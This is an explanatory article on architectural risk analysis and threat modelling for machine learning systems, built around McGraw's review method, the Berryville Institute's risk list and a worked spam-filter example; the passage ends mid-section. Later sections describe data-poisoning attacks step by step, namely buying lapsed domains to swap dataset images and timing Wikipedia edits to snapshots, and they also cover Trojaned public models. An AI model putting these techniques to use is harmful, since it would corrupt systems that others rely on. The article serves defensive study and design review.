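# Architectural risk analysis of machine learning systems

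## What is an architectural risk analysis of a machine learning system?

Architectural risk analysis is a structured review of a system's design that identifies and ranks security risks. It comes from software security, the branch of engineering concerned with building programs that resist attack. Reviewers usually work from a diagram of the system, and many call this work threat modelling. Since 2019, a small group of researchers has applied the method to machine learning, meaning software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than rules a programmer wrote.

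### Bugs and flaws

Suppose a website identifies mushrooms. A visitor uploads a photograph, and the site returns the name of a species and a verdict on whether it is safe to eat.

A script on the site shrinks each photograph by sending a command to the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The script inserts the visitor's file name into that command without checking it. If a visitor names a file `cap.jpg; rm -r photos`, the shell may delete the photo folder, because it treats whatever follows the semicolon as a second command. A programmer can fix this in a line or two by passing the file name as data that the shell never interprets.

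The site's training data is another problem. The site learned to tell species apart from a public collection of labelled photographs that anyone can edit, and it downloads the collection and retrains every month. Someone who relabels enough death caps as field mushrooms will change the site's advice at the next retraining, even though all the code works as intended. Security researchers call this data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants.

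The unsafe file name is a bug, a security weakness in the code that a programmer can fix without changing the design. Relying on a collection open to strangers is a flaw, because the weakness is in the design and remains even if the code works exactly as intended. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) describes a flaw as a deeper problem that may show up in code but results from a mistake or oversight in the design.

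Gary McGraw, then an executive at the software security firm Cigital, introduced the terms "bug" and "flaw" as a pair after a workshop in 2003. In February 2006 they set off a long argument on the Secure Coding mailing list, under the subject line *Bugs and flaws*. Crispin Cowan of Novell said the two words were exact synonyms. Jeff Williams (2006) argued that requirements, architecture, design and code are all models of the same thing, so one problem can be present in all of them. He would look for design flaws in the code, since teams rarely keep their design documents up to date. Brian Chess of Fortify Software had heard a flaw defined as a successful implementation of your intent, and doubted that a distinction based on intent was much use. McGraw (2006) rejected that definition because he also counted unintended problems as flaws, such as an interface that its designers never meant to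 expose but that becomes exposed over time, with no check on who is calling it. He asked how a scanning tool was supposed to find something that is missing.

The more lasting difference between bugs and flaws is in how they are fixed. Ken van Wyk wrote in the same thread that a bug may take a couple of lines to fix, while a flaw may require a redesign. For Gunnar Peterson (2006), a bug calls for a local fix, and a flaw may need a countermeasure at a different level of abstraction. Van Wyk still thought of the two as ends of a continuum, and the mushroom site supports his view. Arce and colleagues trace shell injection to designs that mix data and instructions in a single string. If the site's designers had ruled out building shell commands from text, the programmer could not have made this mistake. The file name problem is a bug in one script, but it also suggests that the design will produce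 more bugs like it.

### Drawing the system

To find the flaw in the mushroom site, a reviewer needs to see the whole system. McGraw's *Architectural Risk Analysis* (2006), a chapter of his textbook on software security, recommends starting with a one-page overview, typically boxes and arrows on a whiteboard. He observes that on many projects, too few of the people involved can say what the software does.

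One common form of overview is the data-flow diagram. Adam Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, an account of the method he ran there, lists its four types of element: processes (running code), data stores (data at rest), external entities (people and systems outside the designers' control), and data flows (movements of information between them). A typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements. The company chose this form partly because many attacks involve data moving through a system.

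Microsoft added trust boundaries to the standard diagram, drawn as dotted lines between parts that operate at different levels of privilege. More broadly, a trust boundary is any place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

On the mushroom site's diagram, the visitors and the public collection are external entities. Most web developers would automatically draw a trust boundary between the visitors and the upload page. The boundary between the public collection and the site's own copy is easier to leave out, because the site fetches the data itself, on its own schedule, from something that looks like a reference work. Once that boundary is on the diagram, an obvious question for the reviewer is who or what checks the labels as they cross it.

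Whatever does the checking is a control, a measure that removes or reduces a risk. According to McGraw's chapter, a control must prevent the risk or at least detect it when it occurs. In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) suggest several controls that would fit here, including keeping datasets under version control, so that every change is recorded, and screening the data for outliers before training. They note that restricting who may handle the data is not really feasible with public sources. The site's owners would have to change the design instead. They might accept only labels that two known experts have confirmed, or give up the collection.

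Controls create risks of their own. To detect leaks of confidential data, McGraw and colleagues advise logging the queries users send to a model, but they warn that the log can itself become a serious privacy risk.

### The machine learning pipeline

The boundary around the public collection matters because of how a model acquires its behaviour. The machine learning pipeline is the chain of steps from gathering data to putting a model into use.

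It starts with raw data, here the photographs in the collection. Engineers turn these into datasets by throwing out blurred pictures, resizing the rest to one size and making sure each is labelled with its species. They then divide the result into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set. The engineers use the validation set to adjust settings and watch for overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples and does badly on new ones. They keep the test set aside until training is over, then evaluate the finished model on it.

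The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At first its answers are guesses. During training, a program feeds it photographs, compares its answers with the labels, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the answers. After many repetitions, the answers are mostly right. If the model also does well on the test set, the engineers install it on the site, where it receives photographs that were in none of the datasets and returns a species for each. This last step is called inference.

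McGraw and colleagues divide the pipeline into nine components and show how Google's neural translation system fits them. Its raw data included Wikipedia articles and news sites. Google's engineers arranged the text into pairs of sentences in two languages, separated training pairs from test pairs, trained the model until its scores on the test set were consistent, and then used it to run the Google Translate page.

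In an ordinary program, a rule that white gills call for caution would be a line of code that a colleague could read and challenge. A trained model learns the nearest equivalent from the photographs and stores it across its parameters. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies, explains that a model's way of deciding comes from its data, so anyone able to tamper with the data can change how it decides. Choosing where the data come from is therefore as much a design decision as choosing which parts of a system may control which others. McGraw and colleagues go further and judge the data to be a far greater security risk than the learning algorithm.

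Testing offers limited protection. If the test photographs come from the same collection as the training photographs, both sets contain the stranger's false labels, and a model that classes death caps as edible scores well for doing so. Even when the labels are correct, a good score on examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data guarantees nothing about performance on a different distribution in production, as *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, Bonett and colleagues, 2019) points out.

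### From "penetrate and patch" to design review

In the 1990s, companies mostly looked for security problems after release. They sent in a tiger team, a group of friendly attackers, and patched the holes the team got through. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) argued that companies should abandon this "penetrate and patch" routine and analyse security-critical code during development, using techniques that had already worked in software safety.

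Some of the effort that followed went into code. In an interview with Rik Farrow for the computing association USENIX, McGraw said that a 1995 US defence research grant for finding buffer overflows, a common memory error, led to early static analysis, in which a tool scans source code without running it. Other effort went into design, including a threat modelling method that Microsoft first documented in 1999, in an internal paper by Praerit Garg and Loren Kohnfelder. Shostack reports that Microsoft later built threat modelling into the development process for all its products with significant security or privacy risks. McGraw's 2006 textbook included architectural risk analysis alongside code review. In 2014, Arce and colleagues still saw much more attention going to common types of bug than to secure design.

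McGraw thought machine learning was then repeating the pattern of the 1990s, in which a spectacular attack drew a burst of press coverage and then the next attack followed. In January 2019 he and three associates founded the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning to apply the lessons of software security to machine learning, according to The Parallax's 2019 interview *Freshly (un)retired, Gary McGraw takes on machine-learning security (Q&A)*. The founders thought most earlier work dealt either with particular attacks on running systems or with operations, meaning how to protect a system already in place. They singled out a paper by Nicolas Papernot, which applied a classic list of security principles from the 1970s to machine learning, as only beginning to address design.

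That criticism comes from people promoting their own method, but a separate team made a similar one. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) drew on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that most published studies attacked or defended a single model in isolation, whereas vulnerabilities in the systems they examined often came from how ordinary program logic combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it processed data outside the range they could handle, a problem that making each model more accurate would not have fixed.

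The institute published its analysis of a generic machine learning system in January 2020, with a list of 78 risks. Shostack reviewed it in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday*, where he called it an important step and mentioned it alongside work from Microsoft that he had discussed a month earlier. In January 2024 the institute followed it with an analysis of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The institute does not think the field has come far since. Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when practitioners talked about buffer overflows and penetration testing. Now they talk about red teaming, which is a return to the earlier tiger teams, and about prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input that the model follows as an instruction, against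 the wishes of the system's owner or user.

### Architectural risk analysis or threat modelling?

People disagree about what to call design review because they define "threat" differently. McGraw's chapter uses the word in an older sense, to mean the actor who is the source of danger, such as a fraudster or a malicious hacker. The chapter defines risk as the probability that an asset will suffer an event of a given negative impact, and gives the formula as probability times impact. By this definition of threat, a threat model is a catalogue of likely attackers. Microsoft used "threat" to mean the thing that might go wrong, and "threat modelling" to mean the entire examination of a design. McGraw thought Microsoft's process was sound and told readers to use it, "but please don't call it threat modeling". TaoSecurity's *Threat Model vs Attack Model* (2007) agreed with him.

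Shostack noted that people used "threat" for both attackers and risks, and "threat modelling" for both working out a system's security requirements and analysing its design. He did not rule on which usage was right, and he saw no single correct way to do threat modelling. Usage has largely followed his view. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling from the Front Lines* (2012) describes a search for insecure design that starts from a system's processes, data stores, data flows and external entities, which is plainly a design review. By 2019 McGraw and colleagues were themselves writing "architectural risk analysis (sometimes called a threat model)", and Shostack, in his review of their 2020 report, saw little value in fighting over the terms. A few people treat one as part of the other. The lecture slides of RIT's *Threat Modeling*, for example, present threat modelling as a tool for architectural risk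 analysis.

Between people who review designs, then, the choice of name is mostly habit. In machine learning research "threat model" often means something narrower, a set of assumptions about what an attacker can do. Evtimov and colleagues describe the standard one for neural networks. The attacker may replace an input $x$, say an image, with any $x'$ for which

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \varepsilon,$$

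where the left side measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under such changes. A paper can state a threat model of this kind with complete precision and contain no review of a design at all. The stranger who relabels death caps falls outside it, since she never touches the photograph that a visitor uploads.

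### Security of machine learning, and machine learning for security

Security products also use machine learning, and McGraw and colleagues separate "security of ML" from "ML for security", which some earlier papers had treated together. A spam filter that learned from labelled mail is an example of machine learning for security. Spammers may be able to send mail that gradually teaches the filter to let their messages through. That risk concerns the security of machine learning, and an architectural risk analysis of the filter should cover it.

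McGraw told Fortune (2026) that current benchmarks tend to measure how well AI systems perform security tasks, not how secure the systems are. A model may be excellent at finding security flaws in other people's software and still follow an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document.

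## How is the analysis carried out, component by component?

A team needs both McGraw's 2006 chapter, which describes how to hold a review, and the Berryville Institute's 2020 report, which lists what can go wrong in a machine learning system. The report has almost no instructions for running the review, and the chapter, which McGraw wrote about ordinary business software, doesn't cover training data.

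### Three ways to examine a design

In *Architectural Risk Analysis*, McGraw recommends examining the one-page overview in three ways. He calls them attack resistance analysis, ambiguity analysis and weakness analysis.

In attack resistance analysis, reviewers compare the design with known attacks. They may start from STRIDE, Microsoft's checklist of six kinds of attack: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have). When an attack seems to fit, they can estimate the effort it would take by drawing an exploit graph, a flowchart of the access an attacker would need at each stage. McGraw considers this step very good at finding known problems but not very good at finding new ones.

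In ambiguity analysis, at least two people study the design separately, then meet and explain to each other how the system works. McGraw came upon the method in 1998, while reviewing an early version of Java Card, a system for running small programs on smart cards, for Visa. His team had gone through its private lists of possible flaws, and none of the standard attacks obviously applied. But when the reviewers began to describe how the cards worked, their disagreements pointed to security risks. McGraw also credits the method with finding a flaw in a complex new encryption system that accidentally used key material to encrypt itself, which left few enough possible keys for an attacker to search. The drawback is that the method works best with very experienced analysts, and people learn it best by apprenticeship.

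Weakness analysis examines what a system relies on but its designers did not build, such as libraries, operating systems and networks. Reviewers list their assumptions about each and ask what would happen if an assumption failed. McGraw's examples include a poisoned compiler and a standard Java facility for calling programs on other machines. When that facility turned out to fail open, meaning that a failure left it unprotected, every system that relied on it was exposed to the same attack.

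The team then estimates the probability and impact of each risk, ranks the risks and recommends controls. McGraw wants someone from outside the design team to take part, because designers build up assumptions about their own system. He offers the procedure as an alternative to the usual practice in 2006, when each team of experts worked in its own way and nobody could compare the results.

### Seventy-eight risks, or seventy-nine

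Attack resistance analysis requires a list of known problems, and McGraw and colleagues wrote one for machine learning. They drew the nine components of the pipeline as a diagram, with ovals for processes, rectangles for things or collections of things, and arrows for flows of information. They then listed the risks at each point in the diagram, followed by controls.

| Component | Kind | Risks | Controls | An example of a risk |
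|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raw data in the world | Collection | 13 | 9 | `raw:12:sensor`: an attacker blinds a sensor that supplies the data |
| 2. Dataset assembly | Process | 8 | 2 | `assembly:6:filter`: an attacker who knows how the filtering works designs inputs around it |
| 3. Datasets | Collection | 7 | 2 | `data:1:poisoning`: an attacker alters the training data |
| 4. Learning algorithm | Process | 11 | 6 | `alg:9:hyperparameters`: an attacker changes the settings that control training |
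| 5. Evaluation | Process | 7 | 2 | `eval:3:cooking the books`: someone arranges the test data to make the model look good |
| 6. Inputs | Collection | 5 | 2 | `input:3:dirty input`: an attacker adds noise to what the model receives |
| 7. Model | Collection | 5 | 1 | `model:5:steal the box`: an outsider copies the model by studying its answers |
| 8. Inference algorithm | Process | 6 | 2 | `inference:5:user risk`: users reveal their interests to whoever runs the model |
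| 9. Outputs | Collection | 7 | 0 | `output:1:direct`: an attacker changes an answer on its way to the recipient |

Each label consists of the component, a number and a short name. For instance, `[raw:8:looping]` is the eighth risk to raw data, in which a model's output returns to it as input. The control with the same label is to look for loops in the data streams and avoid them. Controls that apply to a whole component have the word "generic" in place of a number. One example is checking raw data for mismatched units.

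The analysis lists far fewer controls than risks. It has 26 controls for the nine components, a third of them for raw data and none for outputs. The only control for the model is to watch the output you provide, because others can use it against you. McGraw acknowledged the imbalance in Dark Reading's *Architectural Analysis IDs 78 Specific Risks in Machine-Learning Systems*, where he said the work was more about identifying risks than about what to do with them. He thought identification was "more than half the battle". A reviewer who finds a risk on the list will often have to design the remedy alone.

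Another ten risks affect the system as a whole. Users may trust a model too much, or give up on a useful one after an unexpected mistake, and such misunderstandings can spread to policymakers and damage a company's reputation. People learn to ignore a detector that raises too many alarms. An error in a model's output can carry over into a larger decision, and bias in the data can lead to illegal discrimination. The remaining four are closer to ordinary computer security: tampering with data as they travel between components, malicious insiders, denial of service, and confusion between data and commands, the weakness behind the mushroom site's unsafe file name. McGraw and colleagues list no controls for any of the ten.

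They give the total as 78, but the printed risks add up to 79, with 69 for the components and ten for the system. This is probably because two of the inference risks, `inference:3:hyperparameters` and `inference:3:confidence scores`, have the same number. In slides for a July 2022 talk, McGraw counted five inference risks instead of six, which brings the total to 78. The slides include the ten system-wide risks in that total, although Dark Reading reported 78 risks across the individual components and Shostack treated the ten as additional. Other labels are also wrong. For example, the control for hosting is marked `inference:3:hosting`, although hosting is risk 4. Citing a risk by name as well as number therefore helps avoid confusion.

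### The top ten, and the attacks

From the full list, McGraw and colleagues picked the ten risks they believed to be the most important:

1. Adversarial examples: inputs that an attacker has altered, often very slightly, so that the model misjudges them.
2. Data poisoning.
3. Online system manipulation: nudging a system that continues to learn while in use.
4. Transfer learning attack: compromising a ready-made model that other people build on.
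5. Data confidentiality: extracting sensitive training data from a model.
6. Data trustworthiness: relying on sources that are unsuitable or open to tampering.
7. Reproducibility: reporting results so poorly that nobody can repeat them.
8. Overfitting.
9. Encoding integrity: preparing data in a way that distorts what the model learns.
10. Output integrity: tampering with answers between the model and whoever uses them.

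The authors give no scores or criteria for this order. They put adversarial examples first even though they consider data the most important part of the system to secure and think adversarial examples get so much attention that they crowd out other risks.

They divide the ten into risks that come from an attacker's deliberate actions and "intrinsic design flaws", which well-meaning engineers create by mistake. They do not sort the list, but reproducibility, overfitting and encoding integrity clearly need no attacker. Suppose that engineers train a model to tell cats from dogs and include the camera data stored with each picture. If the dogs are all high-resolution stock photographs and the cats are mostly memes from Facebook, the model will probably end up classifying pictures by their camera data instead of the animal, even though nobody has attacked it. An attacker who finds out can still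 exploit the mistake by editing the camera data, so the two kinds of risk often overlap. In his 2022 slides, McGraw gave such flaws as a reason to avoid the common name "adversarial machine learning", which implies that there is always an attacker.

In this analysis, an attack exploits a set of risks in a coordinated way. Attacks fall into six types, based on whether the attacker manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts information, and whether the target is the data, input or model.

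| Target | Manipulation | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Publishing false figures to mislead a model that forecasts prices | Questioning a model to learn details of its training data |
| Input | Altering a stop sign so that a model reads it as a speed limit | Working out features of a patient's medical record from the dose a model recommends |
| Model | Publishing a model with hidden behaviour and waiting for others to adopt it | Copying a private model's behaviour or parameters |

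When a system learns from the inputs it receives while in use, a single message can be both data manipulation and input manipulation. The analysis separates the two by their effects. Input manipulation changes how the system treats the malicious message itself, while data manipulation changes how it treats later messages.

They also identify three attack surfaces, or places where an attacker can reach the system. The running system is the easiest to attack, because outsiders can usually study it at length. The engineering process is less visible to outsiders, but it determines everything the system does, and sensitive data may be most exposed there. The data sources are even less visible, and may be the easiest to tamper with undetected.

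### Ten design principles

Lists of risks and attacks go out of date, so the second half of the 2020 report consists of design principles that should help against attacks nobody has thought of yet. McGraw and colleagues took them from *Building Secure Software*, a 2001 book by John Viega and McGraw, who had adapted a list that Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in the 1970s.

*Secure the weakest link* means defending whatever is easiest to attack, which in machine learning is often the data. The authors suggest thinking of data as money and asking where it comes from, how the system stores it and whether counterfeit money would help an attacker. *Practice defense in depth* means using several different controls, so that one can stop what another lets through. The authors argue that the two principles are compatible, because a system is like a chain, only as strong as its weakest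 link, only when each part does a separate job. Overlapping controls can together be much stronger than any one of them.

Three principles limit the damage when something goes wrong. Under *fail securely*, a classifier that is unsure of its answer may be safer giving no answer than telling a stranger how unsure it is. *Follow the principle of least privilege* means granting only the access a task needs, for only as long as it needs it, so a system that has finished training should lose its access to the training data. *Compartmentalize* means dividing the system so that a break-in at one point does not spread. The authors warn that the stages of a pipeline often make poor trust boundaries, and that engineers commonly put everything into one large software container without internal boundaries. A reviewer therefore needs to draw the trust boundaries separately rather than assume they match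 the outlines in the nine-component diagram.

*Promote privacy* and *remember that hiding secrets is hard* both apply because a model retains something of its training data. One promising technique is differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation so that someone who sees the result cannot tell whether it included a particular person's data. *Be reluctant to trust* applies to the people who collect the data and the outside tools that process them. *Use your community resources* means using software and models that have survived public scrutiny, though somebody may have published a model in order to attack its users.

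The last principle, *keep it simple*, conflicts with defence in depth. To protect confidential training data, for example, the authors suggest restricting access to the data, anonymising it, keeping a history of users' queries and blocking combinations of queries that could reveal a secret. Each layer may stop a leak that the others miss, but it also adds code that can fail, and the query history brings back the privacy risk of logging. The authors call balancing the two principles "a tricky task" and offer no rule for doing it. One way to ease the conflict is to find a change that makes some of the layers unnecessary, such as training the model without the confidential data so that it cannot leak it.

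### A worked example: a spam filter

Suppose a company that hosts e-mail for small businesses wants a spam filter. Its engineers download a public language model, which has already learned general patterns of English, and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on their own archive of labelled messages. Users can mark any message as "spam" or "not spam". Every night a program retrains the filter on 5,000 of the day's messages, made up of all those that users marked and a random selection of the others. The filter writes a verdict and a confidence score, such as 0.93, into each message's header, where the recipient can read both.

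The reviewers first match the design to the nine components.

| Component | In the spam filter |
|---|---|
| Raw data in the world | Customers' mail and clicks, and the text behind the public model |
| Dataset assembly | The nightly program that selects messages and attaches labels |
| Datasets | Each night's training, validation and test messages |
| Learning algorithm | The fine-tuning program |
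| Evaluation | A script that puts the new filter into service if it scores well enough on the test messages |
| Inputs | Incoming mail |
| Model | The fine-tuned filter now in service |
| Inference algorithm | The server program that runs the filter on each message |
| Outputs | The verdict and the confidence score |

They then go through known attacks, using the six types as a checklist. Data manipulation looks easy. A spammer can open fifty accounts, send spam to them and click "not spam" once a day in each, which would supply 50 of the 5,000 messages, or 1%. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made a filter called SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages, and showed that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular e-mails. SpamBayes was a simpler, statistical filter, so the same 1% might do more or less harm to a fine-tuned language model,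 but the result is reason enough to take the risk seriously. The evaluation script offers little protection, because its test messages come from the same night's mail and clicks.

Spammers routinely use input manipulation. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) includes e-mails designed to evade spam filters among its examples of adversarial inputs. This design makes such manipulation easier, because a spammer with an account can send himself a draft, read the score, change a few words and try again until the score is low enough. The relevant label is `inference:3:confidence scores`. The scores may also help with data extraction. A rival who has a copy of a confidential message could try to tell from the filter's confidence whether that message was in the training data, and so whether a customer had received it.

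For the ambiguity analysis, two reviewers separately write down how a message becomes a training example. They agree about the messages that users clicked on. For the rest, one reviewer assumes that staff supply the labels, and the other assumes that the program reuses the filter's verdict. The engineers confirm that it reuses the verdict. If the filter wrongly blocks an invoice and the customer never looks in the spam folder, that invoice can enter the next night's training data as an example of spam. This risk, `raw:8:looping`, can arise without an attacker.

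In the weakness analysis, the engineers examine the public model, whose publisher they have assumed is honest and competent. If the publisher, or someone who tampered with the download, trained the model to pass any message containing a certain phrase, the fine-tuned filter may do the same. McGraw and colleagues call this risk `model:2:Trojan`.

The reviewers now have five risks. They score each risk's likelihood from 1 (not expected in ten years) to 5 (expected every month) and its impact from 1 (a nuisance to a few customers) to 5 (a threat to the business), then multiply the two scores. They then propose design changes and rescore each risk as if the company had made all the changes.

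| Risk | Score before | Design change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spammers poison the training data with false clicks | 4 × 5 = 20 | Take labels only from a panel of customers that the company selects | 2 × 5 = 10 |
| Spammers use the confidence scores to tune their messages | 5 × 3 = 15 | Send out the verdict without the score | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| The filter's own mistakes become training labels | 4 × 3 = 12 | Have the panel label a random sample of its mail, including the spam folder | Removed |
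| The public model contains hidden behaviour | 2 × 5 = 10 | Train a smaller model from scratch | Removed |
| The model leaks customers' private mail | 2 × 4 = 8 | Train only on mail from panel members who have agreed to it | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The panel breaks the loop, because the filter no longer influences either the labels or the choice of messages to label. It also keeps out false clicks, as long as the company picks the members instead of accepting anyone who volunteers. Some poisoning remains possible, since spammers still decide what their spam contains. If they fill it with words typical of invoices, training on correct labels will still make the filter more likely to mark invoices as spam. Limiting the number of training messages from any one sender would help.

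Other changes have drawbacks. Without the scores, customers cannot choose how strict the filter should be, and McGraw and colleagues warn that a system without confidence scores is much harder to use correctly. The company could keep the scores for its own staff, but this would only reduce the risk, because spammers can still see whether a test message reaches the inbox. A smaller model trained from scratch would probably let through more spam, so the owners may prefer to accept the small chance of a Trojan.

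McGraw and colleagues advise dealing with the most serious risk before the easiest one, and stopping when the risk in every component is at an acceptable level, which depends on the business. In this case the company doesn't need to wait, because it can remove the scores from the headers in a day, while it is still recruiting the panel.

All these scores are illustrative, and the 2020 report prescribes no such arithmetic. McGraw's chapter does describe a traditional formula for a yearly loss,

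$$\text{ALE} = \text{SLE} \times \text{ARO},$$

where ALE is the annualised loss expectancy, SLE the cost of a single incident and ARO the expected number of incidents a year. In his example, an unauthorised trade on a share-dealing system costs $150 to reverse. A hundred of them a year would cost $15,000, which the owners can compare with the price of a fix. The spam filter's scores have no such unit, and a score of 20 does not mean twice the danger of a 10. They are also easy to upset. If a reviewer raises the likelihood of a Trojan from 2 to 3, its score goes from 10 to 15 and it moves from fourth place to joint second.

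McGraw prefers to sort probabilities into high, medium and low because he has seen organisations use "pretend-precision" figures such as 68.5% and end up arguing about decimals. Better numbers may not become available for AI. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) sees no prospect of a security meter for AI and recommends managing the risk through good assurance processes. The spam filter table is useful for its column of design changes, which would be much the same if the reviewers had written "high" and "low".

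### Shostack's review, and the trouble with lists

In his review on Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack found the 2020 report's list hard to use. He could not tell which problems belonged under `raw:1:data confidentiality` and which under `raw:3:storage`, since insecure storage is one way to lose confidentiality. Some entries seemed to him to describe what an attacker might do, others what might go wrong, and others the consequences. He also found some of the names puzzling, such as "trustworthiness" for tampering with input data.

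The spam filter example supports his point. The false clicks fit at least seven labels: `raw:2:trustworthiness`, `assembly:2:annotation`, `data:1:poisoning`, `data:6:supervisor`, `data:7:online`, `alg:1:online` and `inference:1:online`. The feedback loop fits three. Two teams could find the same flaws and report very different numbers of risks, so the number of labels doesn't measure how dangerous a system is. The repetition is still useful, because a reviewer who overlooks a problem at one component may notice it at the next.

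Shostack also asked when and how a team should use the list. People can remember STRIDE's six categories during a meeting, but he compared the 78 risks to a library. He found the report more useful as "an analysis, rather than an analytic tool", although someone could build a tool around it. He considered these usability problems that an experiment could measure, and suspected that specialists in machine learning security would benefit more from the report than general engineers or security staff. Neither the report nor the review includes such an experiment, or any figure for how many flaws a reviewer using the list would miss.

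A more basic objection is that people can use a generic list instead of thinking about the particular system. McGraw made much the same point about checklists in 2006. He wrote that people who stick to a checklist are unlikely to discover a new attack, and that it is not a powerful tool in inexperienced hands. He recommended keeping novices away from architectural risk analysis altogether, which would exclude some of the 2020 report's intended readers, since they include machine learning engineers with little background in security.

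McGraw and colleagues anticipated the objection. They wrote that "each possible ML design deserves its own specific ARA" (architectural risk analysis) and offered the generic version as a head start. The institute (BIML) followed this advice in 2024 when it adapted the list to large language models. Evidence from practitioners also supports them. When *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) asked practitioners whether particular attacks were relevant, they based their answers on the application, its deployment or its purpose. The paper concluded that threat modelling should always take the specific context into account.

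The answer is sound, but it depends on reviewers doing the second analysis. In the spam filter, `raw:8:looping` would have prompted someone to ask about loops, but it would not have revealed that the nightly program reuses the filter's verdicts. That came out only because two people had read the same design differently. *FRAME* (2025) presents an automated risk assessment for owners who know their system but are not experts in attacks on machine learning. Automation could make reviews more consistent, which McGraw wanted in 2006. It would still need a correct description of the system, and the reviewer who thought that staff labelled the unclicked mail would have given it a wrong one.

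## Which design flaws arise in collecting and assembling data?

The highest-scoring risk in the spam filter came from false clicks, which reached the model as training data without any change to the code. This fits McGraw and colleagues' view that data are a greater security risk than the learning algorithm.

Data determine what a model does, so an attacker who can change the data can change the model's behavior. An attacker can poison the raw data, the program that assembles them or the finished datasets, and can also target the test set and live inputs. The authors compare the problem to early attempts at producing random numbers for cryptography. Programmers mixed values such as the arrival times of network packets, which an attacker could influence, so the result was less random than it looked.

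This ranking is the authors' judgement, and they give no count of incidents to support it. But it fits the experiments below, in which researchers changed what the models did without changing the training code.

### Sources that change after someone has checked them

Some datasets contain web addresses instead of the data itself. LAION-400M is an index of about 400 million captioned images on the web, which users must download from the original sites before training on them. This saves the maintainer storage and avoids some copyright and privacy problems. The flaw is that the content at an address can change after the maintainer indexes it, so the images users download may differ from those the maintainer saw.

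Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called the resulting attack split-view poisoning. It has five steps:

1. The maintainer records an image's address and caption.
2. The owner of the website stops paying for its domain name, which goes back on sale.
3. An attacker searches the public index for lapsed domains that host many listed images, and buys the cheapest.
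4. The attacker puts different images at the old addresses.
5. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on receives the attacker's images with the original captions.

At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M would have cost $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought at least 0.05% of it, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older collection of celebrity faces. COYO-700M was also vulnerable when it was released in August 2022. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the images, and some domains had lapsed in the meantime, so an attacker could have bought 0.1% of the dataset for $1,000.

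To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, returning an error instead of an image. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. The team searched two datasets and found no signs of earlier poisoning.

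Their second attack, frontrunning, relies on timing. Volunteers often revert vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training datasets use periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when a program copied it. For English Wikipedia, the copying began on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady speed, and Wikimedia published the start times. An attacker could therefore predict when a program would reach article $i$:

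$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}}),$$

where $t_0$ is the start of the new snapshot and the bracket is the time the previous snapshot took to reach the same article. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. The attacker makes the edit shortly before the predicted time, and a volunteer who reverts it afterwards is too late.

About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From this and the timing errors, Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% of articles in the other languages they studied. They made no edits themselves, and bans and limits on editing speed, which their estimate ignores, would make an attack on that scale unlikely.

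After hearing from the team, the owners of six datasets, including LAION-400M, began publishing a cryptographic hash of each image, a short fingerprint computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the tool that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. When the check is turned on, the tool discards every image that has changed. Three large datasets published later in 2023 still had no hashes.

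Checking images against their original hashes also rejects harmless images, because honest website owners change their images. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes such as resizing, would keep more of them, but attackers can design images to fool it. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was malicious when the maintainer first indexed it.

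Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order over 24 hours, which they calculated would protect 89.5% of them. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Moderators catch about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the vandalism that gets through by four-fifths. Neither change would stop an edit so subtle that no moderator objects to it, and both work less well on articles that few people watch.

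### How many poisoned documents does a model need?

Earlier studies of language models usually measured poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look hard to attack. A model with 13 billion parameters might be trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens to make up 0.1% of the data.

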